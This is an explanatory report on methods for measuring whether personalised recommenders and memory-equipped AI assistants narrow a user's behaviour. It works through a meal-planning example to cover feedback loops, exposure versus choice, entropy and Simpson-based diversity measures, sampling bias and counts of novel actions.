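# How to measure whether a personalised AI system narrows its user's behaviour

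## What narrowing means and how a personalised system could cause it

A personalised system is software that uses data about one person to choose what to show, suggest or do for that person. Film and music recommenders are familiar examples, and newer ones include chat assistants that remember earlier conversations and agents that shop or book on someone's behalf. They all rely on a profile, which is whatever the system stores or infers about the person and uses to personalise. Because much of the profile comes from past behaviour, the suggestions tend to resemble that behaviour, which may lead to narrowing. Narrowing is a reduction, caused by the system, in the range of things a person does, seeks or can readily choose. The term is neutral, and a person may welcome the change, for example if she eats fewer kinds of dinner because an app found six that she loves.

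The worry became widely known through *The Filter Bubble*, a 2011 book by the activist Eli Pariser. In The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser described the bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online". He argued that the things people are likely to click on differ from the things they need to know, and that the filtering happens mostly out of sight. He gave the example, repeated in WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, of two acquaintances who searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill. One saw news of the spill and its environmental consequences, and the other saw investment tips. The example is weaker than it looks, because a difference between two people's results doesn't show that either person saw less than before, and nobody recorded what either of them went on to read.

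Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, extended the worry to large language models that adapt to individual users. The benefits they list for the individual include speed, usefulness, respect for the person's values and more control over the technology. The risks include dependency, profiling, loss of privacy and what they call bias reinforcement, where feedback loops amplify a person's preferences and leave them with a narrow range of information. They treat benefits and risks as closely connected, since people may rely too much on a particularly useful assistant. Their taxonomy describes what could happen, without ranking the risks by probability or severity. Joshi (2024), in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, warned that an assistant designed to please its user might enclose that user in a "filter bubble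 of one".

### The feedback loop

Suppose Marta, who cooks most evenings, starts using a meal-planning assistant. Each Sunday it shows her six recipes and she accepts the ones she wants. She likes bean and fish dishes equally, and accepts half of the recipes she sees of each kind.

In the first week the assistant has no profile of her and picks six recipes at random. Four use beans and two use fish, and on average she accepts two bean dishes and one fish dish. Those acceptances enter her profile, where they look like a two-to-one preference for beans. If the assistant shares out the next six places in proportion to past acceptances, she will again see about four bean dishes and two fish dishes and accept them in the same ratio, so the chance imbalance from the first week will tend to persist. If it instead fills all six places with the highest-scoring recipes, she will see six bean dishes.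 The assistant will never offer her fish again, and each bean dish she accepts will raise the score of beans further, even though her taste has stayed the same throughout.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines this feedback loop as a recursive process in which people's choices supply the data that train the recommender, and the recommender's output influences their next choices. This complicates measurement because a record of someone's choices reflects both their taste and the options they were shown. In Marta's case, dividing the number of suggestions she accepted by the number she was shown would separate the two, since two out of four and one out of two both give a half. That calculation requires a record of what the assistant displayed, which a log of what she cooked doesn't include.

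*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) studied this feedback loop in simulated communities of 100 users whose underlying preferences never changed. Retraining recommenders on behaviour that earlier recommendations had influenced made users behave more alike, without a corresponding gain in how much they valued what they consumed. Behaviour can therefore change while preferences stay the same, at least under the simulation's assumptions. One of these is that nobody consumes the same item twice, which is more realistic for films than for meals.

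The feedback loop does not always cause narrowing. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes a simulated setting in which users became more alike with a recommender that observed randomly chosen pairs of users and items than with one that learned from its own recommendations. A loop is therefore a reason to look for narrowing, but it is not evidence that narrowing has happened.

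### Four things that can shrink

Exposure is what the system shows a person. It can shrink without anything else changing. Marta may see only bean recipes and still cook fish from her grandmother's notebook. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured exposure in chat assistants. They took preferences from real conversations and wrote 1,000 open-ended questions in the same general categories but about different situations. If a person had asked for cloud functions in Python, for example, the question might be about programming languages for some other job. Then they drew ten answers to each question. With a memory system, all ten answers amounted to the same suggestion for about 34% of the questions, compared with about 6% when the model had no memory of the user. Nobody in the study acted on the answers, so it doesn't show how the assistant's suggestions affect what people do.

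Actions are what the person does, and their range can narrow while exposure stays wide. The assistant may keep showing Marta curries, roasts and soups, even though she picks lentils every time.

The option set consists of the choices a person could in practice find and take at a given moment. It is usually larger than exposure, since it includes whatever she can remember, find by searching, or buy at the corner shop. Barlacchi and colleagues include a version of it in their simulation, where a simulated user who ignores the recommender chooses from a limited set of items that user is aware of. A system can reduce the option set without hiding any recipes. If Marta's assistant also orders the groceries, and the kitchen holds only lentils and rice on Tuesday, she can't cook fish that evening, however many fish recipes the app displays.

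Finally, a person's ability or wish to look further can shrink. After two years of accepting suggestions, Marta may no longer know how to plan a week of meals, or it may no longer occur to her to browse. Kirk and colleagues' category of dependency comes closest to this. This loss is the hardest to detect, because someone who has stopped searching leaves the same log as someone who has found everything she wants. Actions a person begins without a suggestion from the system offer some evidence, but only if the log marks them as self-initiated.

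### How much the person still decides

A recommender leaves the final choice to the person. When it shows Marta six recipes and she picks two, both she and a researcher with access to the log can see the four she passed over.

An assistant with memory usually returns a composed answer instead of a long list. Suppose Marta asks what to cook for guests, and the assistant retrieves her fondness for beans and proposes a cassoulet. She still decides whether to cook it, but she doesn't see the dishes that an assistant without her profile would have proposed. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) count it as an error when an assistant restricts its answer to a stored preference although general suggestions would also be appropriate. They also call this error a filter bubble. In one of their tests, models had to judge whether a stored preference was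 relevant to a request. When the right answer was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time and four language models between 6% and 38% of the time. The newest of the four was GPT-5, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Joshi adds that responsibility is difficult to assign because user and assistant build an answer together over several turns, and their contributions become hard to separate.

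With delegation, the system makes the choice and carries it out. Kirk and colleagues mention financial advisers, built on an early agent program called AutoGPT, that can store a person's statements and execute bank transactions. If Marta's assistant picks the recipes and buys the food, her only part is to step in when she objects. Exposure and action then become one event. The log of her purchases records what the agent did, so a fall in their variety may not be evidence of what she would have chosen.

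### Exploration and exploitation

Exploitation means choosing what one already knows to be good. Exploration means choosing something less well known to gain information that may be useful later, even though the result may be worse now. Pariser complained to The Marginalian that the mathematics behind Netflix's recommendations favoured a film the viewer would rate at four stars over one with an even chance of five stars or one. For a single evening that preference is right, since the second film would average only three stars.

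Dinner is different because Marta can have a good dish again. Suppose her usual curry is always worth four points, a new dish is equally likely to be always worth five or always worth one, and she doesn't tire of either with repetition. Over ten evenings, sticking to the curry yields 40 points. If she tries the new dish on the first evening, she gets three points on average that night. On each of the other nine she can have the better of the two dishes, worth 4.5 on average, for an expected total of 43.5. With three evenings left, the two plans are equal, and with fewer she should stay with the curry. How much exploration makes sense therefore depends on how long the person can use what she learns.

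Both the system and the person can explore or fail to. Chaney and colleagues describe the recommender's dilemma between recommending what the user will probably consume and recommending something less probable that would reveal more about the user's preferences. Barlacchi and colleagues use a single number, τ, to set the balance for a simulated person. When choosing without the recommender, this simulated user picks an item of value V with probability proportional to e^(V/τ). Between dishes worth four and three, the user picks the better one about 98% of the time when τ is 0.25, 73% when τ is 1, and barely more than half the time when τ is 10. A higher τ means more scattered choices but not necessarily more exploration, since someone who orders at random because she no longer cares will also have a high τ.

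### Variety within one person and between people

Within-person diversity is how varied one person's actions are over a period. Between-person diversity is how much people's actions differ from one another's. In one group of three people, Ana eats only curry, Ben only pasta and Chloe only soup. In another, Dev, Ella and Femi each rotate through all three dishes. The first group has no within-person diversity but high between-person diversity, and the second has the reverse. Each group as a whole eats the three dishes in equal shares, so a company that reports only totals across its users cannot tell the two apart.

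A system that turned Ana's group into Dev's would raise within-person diversity and eliminate between-person diversity. Whether that counts as narrowing depends on whose range is measured, which in this report is the individual's. Researchers have not always kept the individual and group levels separate. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 articles, noted that the findings often conflict, and sorted the outcomes by level. It classed filter bubbles as an individual outcome and echo chambers as a group outcome.

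Two simulations by the same team show that the measured effect on diversity depends on both the level (individual or collective) and the comparison (between users or over time). Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* that the feedback loop in online retail increased individual diversity while reducing collective diversity. In a 2026 paper using Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records, they called the individual gain illusory. Simulated users who took more recommendations often ended up with more varied consumption than those who took fewer, very clearly so in music, but individual diversity fell steadily over the 24 simulated months at every rate of taking recommendations.

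That second result needs careful interpretation because the rates ran from zero to one. At zero, the simulated users never take a recommendation, so the recommender cannot be what narrows them. The more likely cause is the rule for unaided choice, which draws 40% of each user's option set from that user's past favourites. Comparing users who take recommendations with users who do not is the informative test of whether the recommender causes narrowing, and in the music data this comparison favours the recommender.

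### Falls in diversity that the system did not cause

People often narrow their behaviour on their own, most commonly because they learn what they like. Marta tries twelve dishes in her first two months, finds four that she enjoys and stays with them. Her diversity drops because her exploration succeeded, in line with the curry calculation.

A change in circumstances can also narrow what she cooks. A new job that ends at eight in the evening rules out dinners that take an hour to make, and a rise in the price of fish rules out fish. She may also choose to cook fewer dishes to meet a goal, such as eating less salt or spending less on food. Or she may run out of new recipes. If the app has 40 that suit her and she tries five new ones a week, she will have tried them all after eight weeks, even if she is still curious.

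Each of these can look exactly like an effect of the system in a log of dinners, and can also become one. Suppose Marta gives up the low-salt diet in March but the assistant is still filtering by it in September. Her goal explains her dinners until March, but much of what she eats after that is due to the assistant's outdated profile of her.

### Three questions for every assessment

Anyone assessing a claim of narrowing has to determine whether the person's behaviour narrowed, whether the system caused it, and whether the person is worse off.

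Finding out whether behaviour narrowed requires a record of actions over at least two periods and a measure of their variety. Finding out whether the system caused the change requires a comparison with what the same or similar people do without the system or without its personalisation. The two answers can differ. Marta's dinners may become less varied because of her new job, with the assistant playing no part. Her dinners may also stay equally varied over a year in which she would have taken up Korean cooking if not for the assistant, in which case the assistant has narrowed her range.

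Whether Marta is worse off depends on what the lost variety was worth to her and what she got in exchange, since routine can save effort or serve a goal. Her accepting the suggestions isn't enough to answer this. Kirk and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that fitting a model to someone's preferences produces outcomes that person would reflectively endorse. Here, endorsing a pattern means approving of it while knowing both the pattern and the alternatives. Marta approved of each bean dish on the Sunday it appeared, but nobody has yet asked her whether she approves of a year of bean dishes.

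## Recording actions and measuring their variety

### What the log has to hold

To measure variety, an analyst needs a log of the person's actions, and how the log is built can change the result as much as the choice of formula. The analyst must decide, for example, what counts as a single action. If Marta makes a pot of lentil soup on Sunday and eats it on three evenings, the log could hold one action or three. Three is right for studying her diet, and one for studying her choices. The same problem arises when an agent places one weekly order for seven meals, because counting orders would hide the variety among the meals.

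Logs also tend to record something slightly different from the action of interest. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) audited six months of logs from a mobile news app, with 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. Each click records that someone opened an article, but the logs don't show how long they spent on it or whether they finished it. Similarly, Marta may accept a recipe on Sunday and never cook it.

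Three evenings in a usable log might look like this:

| Evening | Dish | Cuisine | Who started it | Recipes on screen | Other options that evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Lentil soup | French | Suggestion | Six, each listed by name | Fish in the freezer |
| Tuesday | Grilled mackerel | Japanese | Marta | None | Lentils, eggs |
| Wednesday | Chickpea curry | Indian | Agent | None | Only what the agent had ordered |

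The fourth column records whether the user initiated an action, accepted a suggestion or delegated the action. Some cases are ambiguous, so analysts need a written rule for classifying them. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) divided listening into "organic" streams, which the listener chose, and "programmed" streams, which came from sources such as radio stations and personalised playlists. They counted everything played after a search as organic, although an algorithm had ranked the search results. An analyst who classified those streams as programmed would get different scores for both categories from the same data.

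Matching an action to a list of suggestions afterwards is a poor substitute for recording who started it. Park had 11,440 clicks from days on which the app had also logged a list of recommendations for that user, and 11.29% of the clicked articles were on the day's list. But a list of the same length, drawn at random from everything the app recommended to anyone that day, would have contained the clicked article 9.13% of the time, so many of the matches could be coincidence. The logs don't record whether the list appeared on the user's screen or whether it came before the click. About 65% of all clicks came through the app's headline sections, so it would be badly wrong to credit the recommendation list with everything people read.

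The last two columns record exposure and, as far as it can be known, the rest of the option set. Without them, an analyst can't tell whether someone turned down fish or had no fish available.

The analyst also has to choose a time window. Anderson and colleagues used the first 28 days of each month, so that each day of the week appeared four times. Longer windows tend to give higher scores. If Marta eats only Thai food in January and only Italian food in February, a one-month window contains one cuisine and a window covering both months contains two. The windows being compared should therefore be the same length and, for anything seasonal, fall in the same season. Even a month may be too short to give a reliable score. Anderson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between listeners' diversity scores in consecutive months, and took this as a sign that a month's score is still noisy.

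### Coarse and fine categories

Suppose Marta cooks 20 dinners in March, five from each of four cuisines, and never repeats a dish. In September she again cooks five dinners from each cuisine, but makes only one dish per cuisine. An analyst who counts dishes will find a fall from 20 to four, but one who counts cuisines will find no change.

Finer categories can overstate variety. If every recipe is its own category, a person who eats 20 versions of lentil curry without an exact repeat looks as varied as possible. The right level of detail depends on what the claim is about, and reporting two levels is safer than reporting one.

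Category size may have reversed a finding about whether men or women move around in more varied ways. *The limits of visitation entropy as a summary of mobility patterns* (de Sojo, Lehmann and Alessandretti, 2026) discusses a disagreement between studies on this question. Studies that located people by the phone masts they connected to found more varied movements among men, while GPS data and surveys suggested that women's movements were more varied. Phone-mast data are coarse, so two shops a few streets apart may count as one place. In the GPS data, women made about 13% more visits than men at distances below four kilometres, so the phone-mast data may have merged more of the women's destinations than of the men's. This explanation fits the evidence but remains a conjecture.

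Labels can also change halfway through a study. If the meal-planning app splits "Asian" into "Thai" and "Japanese" in June, everyone who eats both will seem to have broadened their diet that month. The analyst should settle the categories before looking at the results, then apply the same ones to both periods.

### Entropy, the effective number and the Simpson index

The most common measure of variety is Shannon entropy. If p is the share of a person's actions that falls in a category, then her entropy is H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the categories she used. H is zero when all her actions fall in one category, and for a given number of categories it is highest when the shares are equal.

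Marta has 20 dinners in March, five from each of four cuisines. Each cuisine's share is 0.25 and contributes −0.25 × ln 0.25, or about 0.347, so the entropy H is about 1.386. In October she again has 20 dinners, but the counts are 14, 3, 2 and 1. The shares are 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, which contribute about 0.250, 0.285, 0.230 and 0.150, so H falls to about 0.91.

Those numbers are hard to interpret. Someone who goes from four evenly used cuisines to eight has doubled her variety in the ordinary sense, but her entropy rises only by half, from 1.386 to 2.079. The exponential of H is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number of options, which is the number of equally used options that would have the same entropy. The effective number is 4 for March and exp(0.914), or about 2.5, for October. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) treats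 entropy as a measure of uncertainty and its exponential as a measure of diversity. Some researchers use base-2 logarithms and report entropy in bits. The effective number is then 2^H, which has the same value.

The Simpson index is the sum of the squared shares, Σ p². It is the probability that two randomly chosen actions are of the same kind, so a high value means narrow behaviour. Marta's index is 0.25 in March and 0.525 in October. *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) uses the index for species in ecology and notes that economists call it the Herfindahl index and use it to measure concentration. Some researchers report one minus the sum instead, which makes high values mean variety, so a "Simpson score" can't be interpreted without knowing which version was used. One divided by the index is again an effective number, 4 in March and about 1.9 in October.

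October thus has two effective numbers, 2.5 and 1.9, which are both correct but give different weight to rare choices. Both are Hill numbers, which have the formula D = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q)). As *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains, a higher q makes D less sensitive to rare kinds. At q = 0, D is the number of kinds present. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but D approaches exp(H) as q approaches 1.

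| Measure | March (5, 5, 5, 5) | October (14, 3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cuisines used (q = 0) | 4 | 4 |
| exp(H) (q = 1) | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1 / Simpson index (q = 2) | 4 | 1.9 |
| 1 / largest share (q → ∞) | 4 | 1.4 |

A plain count does not detect the change between March and October. But if Marta then replaces the cuisine she cooked once in October with her favourite, giving a spread of 15, 3, 2, the count falls by 25%, from four to three, while exp(H) falls by about 17% and the inverse Simpson index by about 12%. A low q therefore detects the loss of occasional odd choices sooner, but a high q is a better fit if the worry is that a system takes over most of what a person does.

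### The normalisation trap

Researchers often rescale entropy to run from zero to one by dividing it by its maximum possible value. If they calculate that maximum from only the categories the person used, the score may not fall when the person uses fewer categories. For example, if Marta went from choosing ten cuisines equally often to choosing only two of them equally often, her score would stay at 1, because ln 10 / ln 10 = ln 2 / ln 2 = 1.

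The score can also rise when her cooking becomes less varied. Her October dinners, split 14, 3, 2 and 1 across four cuisines, have a normalised entropy of 0.914 / 1.386, or 0.66. If she drops two cuisines and cooks the other two ten times each, the score rises to 1, although her effective number of cuisines falls from 2.5 to 2.

Park's normalised entropy has this form, with a score of zero for people who used only one category. Barlacchi and colleagues' use of the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all shares are equal, has a related problem. They calculated it for each simulated user over only the items that user had consumed, so a listener who plays two songs ten times each gets the same score of zero as one who plays ten songs twice each. Their results on individual diversity therefore show how evenly simulated users spread their consumption over the items they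 consumed, but not how many items they consumed.

Dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of categories on offer avoids this problem. With ten cuisines available, someone who chooses two of them equally often scores 0.30. But the score falls whenever the catalogue grows, even if the person's behaviour stays the same. The effective number of categories has no denominator, so it doesn't depend on the size of the catalogue, which is a good reason to prefer it.

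### Short and unequal records

Someone with three logged dinners can't show more than three cuisines. *Decoding Political Polarization in Social Media Interactions* (2024) shows that when there are at least as many categories as actions, entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, so the effective number of categories cannot exceed the number of actions. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) sets entropy to zero for anyone who engaged with no content in the month before the experiment, which is the same value a person would get for reading 50 articles on a single topic. Someone who was on holiday that month could therefore be recorded as having the narrowest possible diet. It's better to treat months with no actions as missing.

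Longer records have the same bias, but it is smaller. Suppose Marta picks among four cuisines every evening with equal probability, so that her true Simpson index is 0.25. The index calculated from her log is the probability that two dinners drawn from it at random are of the same cuisine. In a log of N dinners, there is a 1/N chance of drawing the same dinner twice, which always counts as a match. The calculated index is therefore 0.25 + 0.75/N on average, or 0.34 for eight dinners and 0.26 for 80. The corresponding effective number of cuisines rises from 2.9 to 3.9, even though her habits are the same.

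A simple way to correct the Simpson index is to draw two different dinners. With n dinners in each cuisine and N in total, the formula becomes Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)). For October, this gives (14 × 13 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (20 × 19) = 0.50 instead of 0.525. Entropy has no exact correction of this kind.

De Sojo and colleagues' mobility data from 543,155 smartphone users in ten countries show how much this matters in practice. In a typical month, a user made 77 visits to 19 different places. The number of visits and the number of places together explained 90.7% of the variation in people's entropy, leaving little to be explained by how they divided their time. Two people can also have the same entropy with different patterns of visits. In one of the paper's examples, a person who visits ten places but makes 56% of her visits to one of them has an entropy of about 2.3 bits, as does a person who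 spreads her visits fairly evenly over five.

They also simulated visits from a distribution whose entropy they knew. Estimates from short sequences were always too low, and became accurate only at about 600 visits. The bias remained after dividing by the logarithm of the number of places, and after applying the Miller–Madow correction, which adds (k − 1)/2N to the entropy of N actions in k categories. The simulated people had 60 possible places and rarely visited most of them, so a log of dinners in four cuisines would need far fewer than 600 entries, but a log of individual recipes or songs may need as many or more.

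Matching people who had made similar numbers of visits to similar numbers of places reduced the gap in entropy between women and men from 5.16% to 0.95%. This matching was appropriate for isolating how evenly people spread their visits. To measure narrowing, the analyst should equalise the number of actions but let the number of categories vary. The number of different things a person does is part of what may have shrunk, and holding it constant would remove that part of the effect.

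To compare periods with unequal numbers of records, the analyst samples from the larger set. Suppose an app has logged 60 of Marta's dinners from one spring and 20 from the next. The analyst draws 20 of the earlier 60 at random, calculates the effective number, repeats the draw about a thousand times, and compares the average with the effective number for the later 20.

Park used this method to compare what the news app recommended with what people clicked. The recommendations covered categories more evenly than the clicks did, by an average of 0.288 in normalised entropy. But the app had recommended many more articles than people clicked. When Park sampled only as many recommendations for each user as that user had clicks, the gap was 0.032 among people with at least five clicks and 0.010 among those with at least ten. Some of that fall may be due to leaving out the least active users, since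 the 0.288 figure includes them.

A larger share of the gap between clicks and recommendations remained under a different measure, the Herfindahl index. Among the 251 users with the fullest records, the index was still 0.082 higher for clicks than for an equal number of recommendations. The normalisation trap may explain why the two measures differ. Park's entropy does not account for how many categories a person used, so if people clicked in fewer categories than they were shown, only the Herfindahl index would reflect it. Neither comparison followed people over time, so neither can show whether anyone's reading narrowed.

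Sampling gives both periods a similar bias but doesn't remove it. It also discards the change in the number of actions, which may itself matter. If a person cooked 60 dinners one spring and 20 the next, the analyst should report both totals next to the diversity scores. Anderson and colleagues instead accounted for volume by ranking each listener among others who were about equally active. Ranks are convenient for tracking individuals, but they wouldn't change if a system narrowed everyone's behaviour by the same amount.

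*Quantifying the diversity in users activity* applied a Herfindahl-based score to music platforms and found that the effect of listening volume on the score levelled off above a threshold. Plotting the score against the number of actions is a quick way to check a new dataset for a similar threshold.

### Taking similarity into account

The measures so far treat lentil soup as no more similar to lentil stew than to sushi. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists some requirements that ecologists have proposed for a measure of diversity, including that merging two identical kinds should leave the score unchanged and that the score should fall when kinds become more similar. Hill numbers use only the shares, so they can't take similarity into account.

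One solution is to represent every item as an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that places similar items close together. Anderson and colleagues describe an embedding that Spotify learned from more than 850 million playlists. It gave each song 40 numbers, so that songs which appear in similar playlists lie near each other. The similarity of two songs is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is one if the vectors point in the same direction and zero if they are at right angles.

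The generalist-specialist score uses this to measure how tightly a person's choices cluster. Waller and Anderson, in *Generalists and Specialists*, devised it for people's activity in online communities, and Anderson and colleagues applied it to music. They average the vectors of all the songs a person played, counting each song as often as she played it, to find her centre μ. Then they take the cosine between each song and that centre, and average those cosines over all her plays:

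GS = (1/Σw) × Σ w cos(s, μ),

where s is a song's vector and w the number of times she played it. A high score means narrow listening.

Suppose someone plays two songs equally often. If their vectors are 20 degrees apart, each lies 10 degrees from the centre and the score is cos 10°, or 0.98. If they are at right angles, the score is cos 45°, or 0.71. The effective number of songs is 2 in both cases. To illustrate similar and dissimilar pairs, Anderson and colleagues compare two Beatles songs with a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

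Another option is to measure the average distance between the items, which researchers call intra-list diversity. If distance is one minus the cosine similarity, the first pair of songs scores 0.06 and the second scores 1, so a high value here means more variety.

The generalist-specialist score extends the Simpson index to items that partly resemble each other. If all the vectors have length one, the square of the score is the average cosine between two plays drawn at random with replacement. If the vectors of different songs are also at right angles to one another, two plays have a cosine of one when they are of the same song and zero otherwise, so the squared score equals the Simpson index.

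In the Spotify data, the score had a correlation of −0.77 with entropy over genres. The correlation is negative because the score rises with narrowness, while entropy rises with variety. The two measures would often agree, but they share only about 60% of their variation, so some listeners would look broad on one and narrow on the other.

Spread is also different from number. A person who alternates between two very different dishes for a year scores 0.71 and looks much more of a generalist than someone who cooks 30 different curries. The effective number of dishes would rank them the other way round. The score also depends on the embedding, so a listener's score could change because other people rearranged their playlists. Spotify retrained its vectors every day, so Anderson and colleagues used the vectors from a single day to keep their measurements consistent.

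*Investigating the Relationship Between User Specialization and Toxicity on Reddit* (2024) describes the generalist-specialist score as low for specialists and high for generalists, the reverse of the formula above. A reader who assumed the wrong direction would mistake narrowing for broadening.

### Within one person and between people

*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) defines diversity separately for the individual and the group. It places every item on a single numerical scale, called genre. Within-person diversity is the variance in genre among the items each user consumed, averaged over all users. Between-person diversity is the variance of the users' mean genres.

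Suppose the dishes in the previous section's example are rated for spiciness, with soup at 2, pasta at 5 and curry at 8. Ana eats only curry, Ben only pasta and Chloe only soup, so their means are 8, 5 and 2. Between-person diversity is 6 and within-person diversity is zero. Dev, Ella and Femi rotate through all three dishes, so each has a mean of 5 and a variance of 6. Between-person diversity is now zero and within-person diversity is 6. Both groups have the same total diversity, as any two groups will if everyone consumes the same number of items and the pooled variance is equal.

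Anwar and colleagues define the filter-bubble effect as between-person diversity divided by within-person diversity. It is strong when people differ a great deal from one another and each keeps to a small range. They define homogeneity as one divided by the square root of the sum of the two squared diversities, so it is high only when both are low. They leave whether a stronger or weaker filter-bubble effect is better to be judged case by case.

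The ratio can be misleading when the question is about individuals. Suppose between-person diversity falls from 6 to 1 while within-person diversity falls from 3 to 1. The ratio drops from 2 to 1, so the filter-bubble effect has halved, but the average person's variance is a third of what it was. To detect narrowing, the analyst has to look at within-person diversity on its own.

Variance also needs a meaningful scale, which spiciness has but cuisine doesn't. It gives more weight to extremes as well. A person who eats only soup and curry has a spiciness variance of 9, which is higher than that of someone who eats soup, pasta and curry in equal parts.

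### When individual and pooled scores disagree

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations*, give an example of why the level matters. They showed each of 100 participants 12 films, six from genres the person had said she liked and six from other genres. Half the participants discussed the films with one chatbot. The other half discussed them with three chatbots, each of which resembled the participant in one respect, such as personality or taste in films, and differed in others. Participants then put films on a watchlist and rated at least three of them.

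Zhou and colleagues mainly measured the Shannon entropy of genres, which they describe as a property of the group's film selections. It averaged 0.92 with three chatbots and 0.76 with one, a statistically significant difference. They also calculated entropy, a Simpson index and intra-list diversity for each participant's own selections. None of these differed significantly between the two conditions, and their correlations with the group measure were weak, between −0.15 and 0.15. Participants also didn't perceive the films as significantly more varied with three chatbots.

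The main result therefore does not show that three chatbots led the average person to choose more varied films. The weak correlation between group and individual scores may mean that they capture different things, as Zhou and colleagues conclude, or that the individual scores are mostly noise. Someone who picked three films can't have an effective number of genres above three if each film has one genre. It is also unclear how the group measure was calculated, because a pooled set of films has a single entropy, yet Zhou and colleagues report a standard deviation for it and correlate it with individual scores. They would need several values to do this, and it isn't clear what those values stand for.

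Individual and group figures sometimes cover different sets of people. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), a field study of AI search, calculates the effective number of topics only for individual readers who consumed at least two articles or AI answers, but its group measures also include people who consumed only one. Excluding these people from the individual measure is reasonable, but a difference between the individual and group results could then come partly from who is included in each.

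### Which measure for which question

For a claim that one person's behaviour has narrowed, exp(H) is the best single measure to start from, because it reflects both how many kinds of thing she does and how evenly she does them. It needs the number of kinds and the number of actions beside it. Other questions call for other measures:

| Question | Measure | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Has she dropped some things altogether? | Number of kinds used | Compare equal numbers of actions |
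| Does one option now dominate? | Simpson index or largest share | State which direction means narrow |
| Are the things she does more alike? | Generalist-specialist score or average distance | Use one embedding for both periods |
| Have people become more like one another? | Between-person diversity | Don't infer anything about individuals |
| Does the system show her less variety? | exp(H) of the items on her screen | Sample exposure down to the number of actions |

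None of these measures depends on the order of actions, so a month of Thai food followed by a month of Italian scores the same as two months of alternating between them. The measures also don't account for whether an action is new to the user. If Marta replaces her four cuisines with four she has never cooked, and cooks them equally often, her effective number stays at 4.

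## Counting novel actions and exploration

Counting novel actions would detect Marta's switch to four new cuisines, which the effective number misses. An action is novel if the person's recorded history contains no earlier action of the same kind. Examples are the first recorded time someone cooks a dish, plays a song or asks ChatGPT about a topic. As with diversity, the count depends on how finely the analyst divides actions into kinds.

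### Three counts

The novelty rate is the number of first-time actions in a window divided by all actions in that window. If Marta cooks 20 dinners in April and six are dishes that don't appear earlier in her log, her novelty rate is 6/20, or 30%.

A stricter measure counts only entries into new categories. Two of the six dishes are Korean, and Marta had never cooked Korean food before, so only the first counts as an entry. An assistant could keep her novelty rate at 30% for years by suggesting variants of one bean stew, while her entries into new cuisines fell to zero.

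The analyst can also calculate the share of novelties that the person later repeats. If Marta cooks three of the six dishes again within eight weeks, that share is 50%. Every novelty needs the same follow-up time, because Marta would otherwise have less time to repeat dishes she first cooked in the last week of the log. A low share may mean that Marta is trying poor suggestions or that she enjoys not eating the same thing twice.

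A repeat doesn't only reflect how much the user liked the first try. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a study of how people find new songs on a streaming platform, examined the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like something more as they encounter it more often. The size of the effect depended on both the music and the listener. A system that keeps playing someone a new song may therefore produce some of the liking that the repeats seem to reveal.

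### Why novelty falls when behaviour stays the same

Suppose someone picks each dinner at random from 50 equally likely dishes, and the log starts with the first dinner. Each dinner misses a given dish with probability 49/50, or 0.98, so the dish is still missing from the log after n dinners with probability 0.98ⁿ. The expected number of different dishes in the log is therefore

D(n) = 50 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ).

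After 30 dinners, 0.98³⁰ is about 0.545 and D is 22.7. After 60 dinners, 0.98⁶⁰ is about 0.298 and D is 35.1. The first 30 dinners therefore include 22.7 new dishes on average, and the next 30 include only 12.4. The novelty rate drops from 76% to 41%, even though the person chooses the same way throughout.

An analyst should therefore compare an observed novelty rate with the expected curve, not with the previous period's rate. If Marta cooks n meals and dish i has probability pᵢ each time, the expected number of different dishes is Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]. But nobody knows how many dishes she is choosing from or how likely each one is. Taking the probabilities from her first month would give every dish she hasn't cooked yet a probability of zero. The forecast for the second month would then be no new dishes, and a single one would look like broadening.

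Shuffling the log avoids this problem. The analyst puts all the dinners from both periods in random order, counts how many dishes appear for the first time in the second half, and repeats this about a thousand times. Suppose Marta's log has 60 dinners, with 20 dishes that she cooked once and 20 that she cooked twice. A dish she cooked once is equally likely to fall in either half. A dish she cooked twice is new in the second half only if both dinners fall there, which has a probability of 30/60 × 29/59, or about 0.246. On average, the second half of a shuffled log will contain 10 + 4.9, or about 15, new dishes. If her real log has 15 new dishes in the second half, there is no sign of a change. If it has six, her rate of cooking new dishes fell faster than chance would explain.

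This method assumes that the order of dinners wouldn't matter if her behaviour were stable. Leftovers and seasons break that assumption. Shuffling whole weeks instead of single dinners helps with leftovers but not with seasons. A faster fall than expected also doesn't show what caused it. To judge the assistant's contribution, the analyst needs to compare her curve with that of similar people without the assistant, at the same number of dinners.

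### Actions that only look new

Marta had been cooking for 15 years when she installed the app. In its first month, nearly every dish she cooked counted as novel, including the fish from her grandmother's notebook. If the 50 dishes in the calculation above were all dishes she had cooked before, all 22.7 "new" dishes would count as new only because the app's history was short.

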